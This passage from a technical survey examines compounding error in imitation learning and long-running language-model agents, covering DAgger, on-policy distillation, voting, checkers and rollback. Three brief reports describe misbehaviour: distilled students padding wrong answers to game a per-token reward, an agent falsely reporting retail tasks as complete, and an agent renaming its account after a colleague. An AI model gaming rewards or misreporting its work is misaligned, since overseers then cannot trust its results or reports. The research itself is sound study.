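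A better test would stop the recordings well before the source finishes learning. Researchers would train the imitator on these early histories alone, then let it run much longer on a similar task. An imitator that had learned the update rule should keep improving, roughly as the source does in the withheld part of its run, while one that had learned only strategies should level off near the best performance it had seen. The task must leave room for this improvement, so Dark Room would be unsuitable if the early recordings already showed the source going straight to the goal.

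Laskin and colleagues trained on histories that ran until the source algorithm had converged, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The longer tests by Wu and colleagues come closer to doing so, because their imitators continued to follow UCB and Q-learning for twice the training length. This suggests that the imitators learned something like the update rule, at least for 32 steps and small tables.

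Researchers could test whether imitation or the transformer causes the failure by repeating the test with an ordinary transformer, a transformer that can write notes, and a recurrent network. They would train each network once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning on long runs. If the ordinary transformer failed under both methods while the recurrent network succeeded, the likely cause would be the transformer's limited serial depth. If every network failed after imitation but succeeded after reinforcement learning, the cause would be the training method.

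The linear algebra experiment also needs a control. One copy of the model should have the textbooks in its context, and another should update its weights by training on them. If only the trained copy could solve the new problems, the sceptics would have strong evidence that weight updates matter. If both copies failed, the model might be too weak, or the books too short, for either kind of learning.

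## Training on the states the imitator reaches

To reduce covariate shift, Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which asks the expert what to do in the states the imitator reaches:

1. Record runs of the expert and train a first imitator on them.
2. Start new runs in which the two share control. At each step, the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the imitator acts.
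3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state these runs visited, including those where the imitator acted.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a smaller β, and finally keep the imitator that does best in validation runs.

Early imitators make many mistakes, and a β above zero keeps them from filling the data with states that a better imitator would never reach. The simplest version sets β to zero after the first recordings.

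Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game like the one Bagnell describes, an imitator trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate future actions. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one, and the cloned imitator often got stuck there. DAgger's early imitators also got stuck, but DAgger then added those situations to the training data, along with the actions the planner would take to escape. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,250 units long.

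### A bound that depends on the expert

Each round of DAgger produces a new set of states, and a policy's loss in that round is its error rate on them. Retraining on all the data selects the policy with the lowest average loss so far. If the loss function is strongly convex, a standard result from online learning guarantees that the imitators' average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. When β is zero, each imitator's loss is its error rate in its own rollouts, so at least one imitator must be about as accurate on the states it reaches as the best single policy is on the collected data.

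If ε is the error rate of that best policy, the final imitator satisfies

cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant,

where u measures recoverability, as before. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

In the earlier three-state process, where u is 1, behavior cloning had an expected cost of 10 because the imitator never returned to the track after leaving it. DAgger adds the off-track state to the data, labeled with the action that leads back. If the new imitator still makes the wrong first move in 10% of runs, it returns one step later, so the expected cost falls to 0.1.

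In the bit-copying example, where u can be as large as T, the bound becomes T²ε, which is no better than for behavior cloning.

The bound is useful only if one policy can be accurate in all the collected states. A network too small for this may get worse in the expert's states as it learns to handle its own mistakes. The guarantee also does not strictly cover the deep networks that people now train this way, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

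### Continuing from an error or repairing it

When the expert is an algorithm, labels are easy to get, even for corrupted states. But the "right" next step from such a state can be defined in two ways.

Suppose that a network is imitating Dijkstra's algorithm on the four-node graph from the first section. It has visited A and C, but has stored 2 as the distance to B instead of 3. Two labels are possible for the next step:

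| | Continuing | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Node to visit | B | B |
| Distance to B | 2 | 3 |
| Distance to D | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Final distances to A, B, C, D | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0, 3, 1, 4 |

The ordinary algorithm produces the continuing label. It uses the stored 2 without checking it, so a network that learns this label perfectly will still finish with two wrong distances. The repairing label requires an expert that checks old entries against the graph. The routes to B through the visited nodes have lengths 0 + 4 = 4 and 1 + 2 = 3, so the distance should be 3.

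DAgger with ordinary Dijkstra as the expert therefore teaches the network to continue after an error. This can prevent the first error from causing others but cannot remove it. An expert that checks its state would make errors easier to recover from, which lowers u, but the network would have to learn a more complicated step. Each step of Dijkstra's algorithm uses only the current node's edges, whereas checking every stored distance requires every edge in the graph.

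To correct an error, a network also needs evidence of it. If a network that counts records has reached 15 instead of 5, the number 15 alone does not reveal the error. Without access to the earlier records, the best the network can do is continue to 16.

In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues adapted DAgger to networks and simpler models that predict physical systems. Their method runs the model from the start of a recorded sequence and pairs each predicted state with the next state in the recording, so it needs no new labels from the expert. If the recording is 1, 2, 3 and the model predicts 5 instead of 2, the method adds the pair 5 → 3. This repairing label can contradict the rest of the data, where 5 leads to 6. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can prevent the method from finding a good model.

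On one recording of a slot car, the standard method learned a linear model whose largest eigenvalue, the factor by which it can multiply an error at each step, was 1.012. Over 300 steps, this amplifies an error about 38 times. Data as Demonstrator lowered the eigenvalue to 0.999 and the prediction error at 300 steps from 0.54 to 0.03. On a second recording, where the original model was already fairly accurate, it lowered the error by only 9%.

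Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, applies a similar idea to text. During training, it sometimes replaces the previous correct token with one the model generated, but the target is still the next token of the original text, which may no longer make sense after the replacement. Dai and colleagues' off-attractor supervision instead used labels that continue from the off-attractor state. For turbulence, this worked far better than keeping the original target.

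### Handing a failing run to a stronger model

A software agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of turns. A stronger language model can serve as the expert. It can often fix the agent's mistakes as well as continue its work, because it can still inspect the code. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) describes a run in which the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over, found it, and wrote and tested a fix.

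To generate training data, the researchers had the student (the imitator) begin each run and the expert take over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and work to the end. They kept only runs whose final code passed the project's tests, and they trained the student only on the expert's turns. Unlike DAgger, this method does not ask the expert about every state the student visited, and it has no comparable guarantee. But because the expert finishes each run, the tests can show whether its corrections worked.

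The students were 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder that had already been trained on expert runs. The expert was a 32-billion-parameter model for the smaller student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the larger one. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problems from software projects. Compared with training on complete expert runs, training on the new data produced relative gains of 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger.

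The larger student scored about 34.4% when trained on 2,000 complete expert runs, and 39.0% when trained on a mixture of 961 runs with a takeover and 961 complete expert runs. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the size of the 4.6-point gain is uncertain. Adding more complete expert runs to the mixture raised the score to 40.0%.

Lauffer and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly. They took the expert and two students trained on its runs, and ran each model 50 times on each of ten problems. They used an embedding model to convert the history at each turn into a vector, then compared the distributions of these vectors. The distance between student and expert fell slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between different groups of expert runs stayed low. The students' histories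 therefore diverged from the expert's, though some of the divergence may reflect harmless differences in style.

### Successful runs that teach bad habits

A run that passes the tests can still contain actions that aren't worth copying. Some students repeatedly read the same files in small pieces before solving an easy problem. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This removed 8.5% of the runs for the smaller student and 3.6% for the larger.

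| Training data | 7B student, SWE-bench Lite | 32B student, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Expert takeover, with both precautions | 17% | 40.0% |
| Repetitive runs left in | 11% | 36.4% |
| Student's own turns also used as targets | 17% | 31.8% |

Leaving in the repetitive runs made the smaller student worse than before this training. A long series of nearly identical actions adds many similar training examples, so a few bad runs can have a large effect. For the larger student, using its own turns as targets removed almost all of the gain, and fine-tuning it only on its own successful runs severely lowered its performance. It therefore makes sense to train a student on the states it reaches, but not to train it to copy its own actions there.

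### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They chose at random whether the teacher or the student acted at each turn, and reduced the teacher's share of turns as training went on. The teacher supplied a training target for every turn, including those where the student acted.

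The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training used 2,338 software tasks. The table shows results on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers could run.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
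| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher to the end | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and the teacher scores each token the student writes. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B student trained this way solved 13% of a 100-task subset, compared with 20% for the one trained with mixed turns. Li and colleagues attribute this slower start to early students quickly getting into hopeless situations. Behavior cloning peaked at 20% on the same subset and then fell to 19%, while training with mixed turns reached 26%.

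Covariate shift was measured by letting the 4B student work alone and comparing its predictions with the teacher's at the same points. The comparison used the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability) over the tokens the student would choose. Behavior cloning first reduced the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training raised it to 0.126. With mixed turns, it stayed near 0.10. This evidence is more specific than the distance between histories because it shows how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's in the states the student itself reaches.

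Li and colleagues also report less looping after mixed training. Among runs that ended without a submitted solution, a language-model judge attributed 23% to repetitive loops, compared with 44% after on-policy distillation. But only about 2% of all runs ended without a submission, roughly seven to ten tasks for each method, so these percentages are weak evidence of a difference.

The reinforcement learning result is also weak evidence, because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, chosen for moderate difficulty, while the other methods used the full set.

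### Whose states, and whose signal

Li and colleagues compare the training methods by the states they use and the source of the training signal:

| Method | States in training | Source of the signal | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | expert's | expert's actions | every step |
| DAgger | mixture, then mostly the imitator's | expert's actions | every step |
| On-policy distillation | imitator's | teacher's probabilities | every token |
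| Reinforcement learning with a checker | imitator's | correctness of the result | once per run |

On-policy distillation can be described as reinforcement learning in which a teacher supplies the reward, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For each token a in state s, the reward is

log π_teacher(a | s) − log π_student(a | s).

If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gave it 5%, the reward is ln(0.1), or −2.3. Training then makes that token less likely.

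GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal.

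Both methods train on the imitator's own states, which removes the mismatch behind covariate shift, but they treat errors differently. In the Dijkstra example, a teacher that continues from the stored 2 would reward a final distance of 3 for D, while a checker that uses the true distances would reward only a run that repaired the error. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach repair without expert demonstrations, but only if the imitator sometimes repairs an error by chance.

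### Do the imitator's own states help?

Comparisons between these methods usually change several things at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed only whether the teacher or the student generated the training text. In both cases, they trained students with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to match the teacher's probabilities on that text.

The Llama student's best average accuracy over three tasks was 72% when trained on its own text and 73% when trained on the teacher's. Training on their own text did help students on tests harder than their training. After training on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, these students did 10% to 15% better on puzzles with four than students trained on the teacher's text. This advantage did not reliably persist after further reinforcement learning.

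The answers in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had few steps in which to compound. On mathematical answers averaging 622 tokens, training on the student's own text gave the highest accuracy, though Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once. Generating new text throughout training also takes a lot of compute, so recorded expert runs may be the better choice for short procedures.

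The states that training needs to cover also change as the student learns. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) recorded passages that a student generated before on-policy distillation. After 40 training steps, 99% of these passages had become less likely under the student, but its predictions on them still differed from the teacher's. DAgger keeps such old states in its data, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation trains on newly generated ones.

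### When the teacher gets lost

Covariate shift can also affect a language-model teacher. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin competition mathematics problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer.

Some of this decline is expected, since a longer beginning can contain more mistakes. But the teacher's next-token predictions also became less certain, while they stayed much more certain when it continued its own text. *ADWIN* (2026) describes the same effect as a reversed exposure bias, in which the teacher has to evaluate text it would have been unlikely to generate.

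This can limit how long a run on-policy distillation can teach. Liu and colleagues found that raising the maximum length in training from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved the student, but the benefit levelled off around 16,000 tokens and performance declined at 39,000. Their remedy adds a reward for tokens after which the teacher's predictions are more certain, which steers the student towards text the teacher can assess. This reward raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score by 2.6 percentage points, and its score on one competition with answers of up to 39,000 tokens by 4.9 points. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists other remedies, such as cutting off the late part of a run, having the teacher rewrite it, or having the teacher and student write it together.

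An exact algorithm such as Dijkstra's applies the same rule to every state, familiar or not, so its label for step 10,000 is as reliable as its label for step 1. DAgger is therefore better suited to copying programs than to copying language models, provided the program's label is the one needed.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of several models, including Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, now use on-policy distillation. Whether it works better than reinforcement learning depends on the student and the teacher.

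*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics, using two students of 1.7 billion parameters. One was a base model, trained only to predict text. The other had already received further training, and its distillation runs limited extreme rewards.

| Method | Base student, average of seven tests | Further-trained student, average of four competitions |
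|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 22.4% | 33.4% |
| Distillation from a 1.7B teacher | 28.1% | 33.4% |
| Distillation from a 4B teacher | 26.7% | 34.4% |

Distillation was clearly better than reinforcement learning for the base student. This is likely because the base student seldom solved a hard problem, so most groups of attempts had no success to compare with the failures. For the more capable student, the two methods were about equal. The comparison doesn't count the teachers' own training. Both teachers had learned through reinforcement learning, so distillation passed on the results of that training instead of replacing it.

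The larger teacher was much more accurate than the smaller one but taught the base student slightly less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's probabilities did not distinguish the student's correct answers from its wrong ones. They also found that distillation mainly helped students find a correct answer in fewer attempts. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model did nearly as well without distillation.

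A student can also exploit a reward given for every token. Suppose a wrong answer of 100 tokens earns a total reward of −10, or −0.1 per token. If the student adds 900 tokens to which it and the teacher assign equal probability, those tokens earn zero reward, and the average rises to −0.01 per token although the answer is still wrong. In some runs, the students' answers grew until they reached the length limit, while in others they shrank to a confident opening sentence. Compressing large rewards with a logarithm raised the base student's average score with the 1.7B teacher from 28.1% to 30.4%.

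Some gains from distillation may not come from the teacher's knowledge. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) removed the teacher and gave a fixed negative reward to the tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. The student improved steadily on competition problems. A fixed positive reward made its output collapse into nonsense.

Armandpour and colleagues tested where the teacher's signal helps by estimating, at many points in a run, which next tokens lead to correct answers. The teacher's corrections agreed better with these estimates in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Even in failed runs the agreement was weak, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.06. Many of the corrections concerned style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

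A checker could show when to trust the teacher, but simply adding its reward to the distillation objective brings little improvement. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) uses correctness to adjust how strongly training follows the teacher. For each problem, the method samples several attempts and calculates the correlation between the teacher's preference for an attempt and whether the attempt is correct. A positive correlation strengthens the teacher's influence, while a negative one weakens or even reverses it. The adjustment applies to every possible next token, including those the student did not choose. Shi and colleagues report better final accuracy and faster learning than ordinary on-policy distillation on eight mathematics benchmarks.

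## Exact state, checks and repeated sampling at run time

A well-trained network may still get 1% of its steps wrong. A long run can succeed anyway if a program around the network carries the state, hides old mistakes or catches new ones. None of these remedies changes the network's weights.

### Letting a program run the algorithm or hold its state

The most thorough remedy is to have a language model write the algorithm as code and let an interpreter run it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including sorting, graph algorithms and arithmetic. The models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in prose, and 17.4% when they wrote Python code and then worked out its output themselves. When a Python interpreter ran the same code, 48.8% of the answers were right, so the gain came from having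 the interpreter execute the code.

The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are weak by the standards of late 2026. But the advantage of using the interpreter grew as the problems got harder, as expected if execution errors compound. Even with the interpreter, about half of the answers were wrong, presumably because the code was wrong. That kind of error does not grow with the horizon, since the model has to write the program correctly only once.

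This remedy requires an update rule that someone can write down exactly, as for Dijkstra's algorithm or the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* did not allow tools, partly because standard programs for its puzzles probably appear in the training data, so running one would reveal little about reasoning. The model must also decide to use the tool. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model with a calculator may still do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong.

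Other procedures, such as sorting a thousand customer complaints by cause, need judgement at every step. No short program can replace the model there, but a program can still keep the count and the list of finished items. Serval tested a weak form of this in the ledger task, where the model never corrected a falsified count on its own. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

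In their MD5 experiment, Pai and Xian had a model keep track of the state and used exact tools for the arithmetic. In one version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and computed each operation three times, with the result decided by majority vote. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the first model passed on a wrong number. Its most common mistake was in reordering the four numbers at the end of a round, a step that a program can do in one line.

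### Steps that see only the current state

A program that holds the state can make a new call to the model for every step and show the model only the instructions and the current state. The model then doesn't see its earlier errors, so it cannot self-condition on them. Telling a model to disregard its errors is less effective. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong drafts in the context led reasoning models to make similar errors, even when the prompt marked the drafts as wrong.

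Short contexts may also keep the error rate from rising. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate after d steps as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ · d/L,

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ is how fast attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its own earlier output reliably. Suppose that the rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.001 percentage points per step. A run of 1,000 steps then succeeds only about 0.2% of the time. If every step starts afresh, d stays at zero and 37% of runs succeed.

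However, isolation does not remove an error that is already in the state.

### Voting on every step

Isolated steps are cheap to repeat. The program can sample each one several times and keep the majority's answer. With three samples and an error rate ε, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, if errors are independent and all wrong samples give the same answer. For ε = 1%:

| Samples per step | Error rate after voting | Success over 1,000 steps |
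|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

The vote has to happen at every step. Voting on final results would be useless here, because only about one complete run in 23,000 is correct.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used isolated steps and voting to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and the model returned one move and the resulting positions.

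For each step, the system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 99.8%, a lead of two votes would give only a 1.5% chance of getting all the moves right, while a lead of three would give 99%. Each extra vote of lead makes errors about 500 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s · ln(s). Asking for several moves per call would be much more expensive, because a vote counts only if the whole sequence matches another, so the cost grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

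Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. They also discarded answers with either of two "red flags", bad formatting or a length over 750 tokens. About 0.1% of short answers were wrong, compared with about 10% of answers over roughly 700 tokens. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps whose first two votes were both wrong.

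The system made every move correctly, though one step took 18 votes. In the wrong answers to that step, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was actually disk 2, and so tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. A program that checked the rules would have rejected this illegal move immediately.

The researchers supplied the plan in their prompt, which told the model to move disk 1 one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 in place. This strategy can be written as a short program. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unreliable calls can carry out a given plan reliably, but not that they can find one. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish execution from insight. In a preliminary test, they let the model divide multiplication problems into parts itself and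 vote on the divisions. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied two 5-digit numbers every time, and two 6-digit numbers 95% of the time.

### When the samples share a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi also suits voting because errors on it were mostly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Voting fails if errors are concentrated in a few steps. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but one of the 1,000 steps has an error rate of 60%. A single sample gets that step right 40% of the time, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of 101 only 2%. With five votes per step, the run's success rate is 31%, compared with 99% when every step has a 1% error rate, and adding more votes lowers it further.

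*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule. As the number of votes grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is right less than half the time. A related formula gives the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two votes' errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3.

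Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, applies this formula to olympiad mathematics and estimates that ρ is negative. But his estimator gives −1/(N − 1) whenever a problem has both right and wrong votes, so it cannot detect shared errors. In the same paper, majority votes among eight attempts solved 39.3 of 50 problems on average, while 20 attempts included at least one right answer to about 45.5. The extra attempts explain some of this difference, but some right answers were evidently outvoted.

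Repeated samples from the same model often contain the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every replication on 28% of its cases from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Written reasoning can make repeated mistakes more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew 74,944 samples from models with reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

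Voting across different models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These exam questions are harder than the steps of most algorithms, so the results show how voting can fail but are weaker evidence of how often it would fail in a long procedure.

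### Looking ahead from a hard step

Checkers Jumping, the puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places, has such hard steps. Pushkin and Abbé found that combining isolated steps with voting fails on them. When the model consistently gets a move wrong, the vote selects the wrong move, and the next call receives a wrong board with no history that could reveal the error. They call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

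Their method, LEAD, gives the model some context back. It first samples the next move several times in isolation and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, the model predicts sequences of eight moves, starting from both the current board and the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote on the current move, and voting continues until one move leads by three votes.

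The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle. A puzzle with n pieces per side takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13.

| Model and puzzle size | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
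| Qwen3-235B, n = 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed at sizes 15 and 17 but nearly always succeeded at 16. The outcome depends on whether the run contains a move that the model usually gets wrong. The length of the run can't explain why the model succeeded at 16 but failed at 15.

Looking ahead works because a correct history helps the model. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move at n = 15 right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Extreme decomposition removes this helpful history along with the harmful history. For o4-mini at n = 13, success fell from 76% to 0% without the earlier starting board, and to 28% when the model predicted no further than the current move.

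LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution in that case, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. It can also miss an error if the first samples all agree on it. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 17 samples will be wrong in 42% of cases, while all 70 samples will be wrong in 3%. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first samples to 70, and token use rose to 43.5 million per solution.

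This puzzle may have a solution that takes much less compute. Most of the errors occurred when the models wrote out the new board and dropped or added a piece in a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé had ruled out external tools because they wanted to study what the models could do alone. In practice, a program could update the board after the model chose the move, as in Podstawski's graph experiments.

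### Checking a step and going back

A checker can reject an answer that a majority would accept. The program then returns to the last accepted state and tries again, which is called rollback. With 1,000 steps, 99% accuracy per step and a perfect checker, checking only the final result would take about 23,000 complete runs to get one right, while checking every step would take about 1,010 calls.

Real checkers make two kinds of error. Let m be the miss rate, the share of wrong steps that the checker accepts, and f the false alarm rate, the share of right steps that it rejects. If the model tries again until the checker accepts a step, and attempts are independent, the remaining error rate is

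εm / (εm + (1 − ε)(1 − f)).

For small ε this is about ε · m/(1 − f). The checker helps only if it accepts wrong steps less often than right ones. Misses determine most of the remaining error, while false alarms mainly add attempts.

Two 2026 papers provide measured rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews checkers of mathematical answers, including a language-model judge and AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measures a checker that reviews an agent's completed retail tasks. The last two columns show the formula's results at these rates for a model with a 1% error rate per step.

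| Checker | Wrong answers accepted (m) | Right answers rejected (f) | Remaining error per step | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0.004% |
| Retail-task checker | 39% | 17% | 0.48% | 0.8% |
| Language-model judge | 34% | 16% | 0.40% | 1.8% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2% | 39% | 0.03% | 72% |

The strict checker is by far the best for a long run. It rejects over a third of the right answers, but it raises the number of attempts per step only from 1 to about 1.7. These projections are rough. The rates come from complete answers or tasks, which may be harder to judge than single steps, and AceMath's come from artificially corrupted answers, whose errors may be easier to detect than a model's own. The formula also assumes that the checker does not keep missing the same error, but a language model might do so if it tends to make the same mistakes as the imitator.

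Bad work has to be repaired as well as rejected. The retail-task checker lowered the share of tasks that the agent wrongly reported as complete from 57% to 21%. But the agent's actual success rate was 40% with the checker and 38% without it, because the checker acted only at the end and repaired nothing.

When errors are rare, most alarms are false. At a 1% error rate, about 96% of the retail-task checker's alarms would be on correct steps. *HALLMARK* (2026) finds the same problem in checkers for invented citations. If 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the best independent checker's alarms are justified. A false alarm wastes little work if the program just samples one step again, but much more if a person has to investigate it or if rollback discards hours of good work.

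*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) tests rollback within a single answer. A detector monitors the model's activations, and an alarm sends the model back to an earlier point in its text. The method improved accuracy even though the detector caught only 27% of errors and raised false alarms on 22% of the problems that the model would have solved. The paper's figures imply that the model would have failed about three quarters of the test problems, so most alarms were justified. At a 1% error rate, only about 1% of alarms would be justified, so the same detector would be of little use.

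Longer intervals between checks also increase the number of false alarms. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter language model reviewed an agent's planned actions. It rejected 16% of correct single actions, but objected to at least one action in 94% of correct sequences of eight. If each objection sent the agent back to the start of the sequence, the agent would have to repeat almost every correct sequence.

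Exact checkers avoid these problems for whatever they cover. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) lists unit tests, type checkers and theorem provers among the tools that can act as such checkers. For shortest paths with positive edge lengths, a program can check a complete set of distances in one pass over the edges. The start must have distance 0, no edge may offer a shorter route, and every other node must have a neighbour whose distance plus the length of the connecting edge equals that node's distance. In the four-node example, the wrong distance of 4 for B fails this test because the route through C has length 3. Partial checks can still miss errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, a check for legal moves would accept a move of disk 1 in the wrong direction, which is legal but breaks the strategy.

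Rollback also needs a correct state to return to and a reason for the next attempt to go differently. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent's memory also does not undo its outside actions. In another run they describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague for information. It renamed its own chat account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Rollback would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

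## What this implies for long-running AI agents

An AI agent that works on a software project for a day has two advantages over most of the networks described so far. Its developers usually train it by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so it has practised in states that its own actions produced. It can also run a test, see the test fail and fix the cause, whereas a network that imitates Dijkstra's algorithm never revisits a node.

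An agent's ability to repair its errors can matter more than its accuracy at each step. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but later finds and fixes 95% of these errors. On average, one error per 2,000 steps then remains, and 61% of 1,000-step runs end with no errors left, compared with 0.004% if every error is permanent. The rate of unrepaired errors limits such an agent. Most evidence about that rate is indirect and comes from how often agents complete tasks of different lengths.

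### Measuring agents in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's task time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR says in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that it measures length because agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

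METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals attempt each task under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

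The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Later steps in such a task depend on earlier ones, which makes horizons relevant to compounding error.

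In METR's data, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, which come from an earlier version of the task suite. METR's (2026) analysis of modelling choices gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, although the 80% figure here is calculated from a percentage change.

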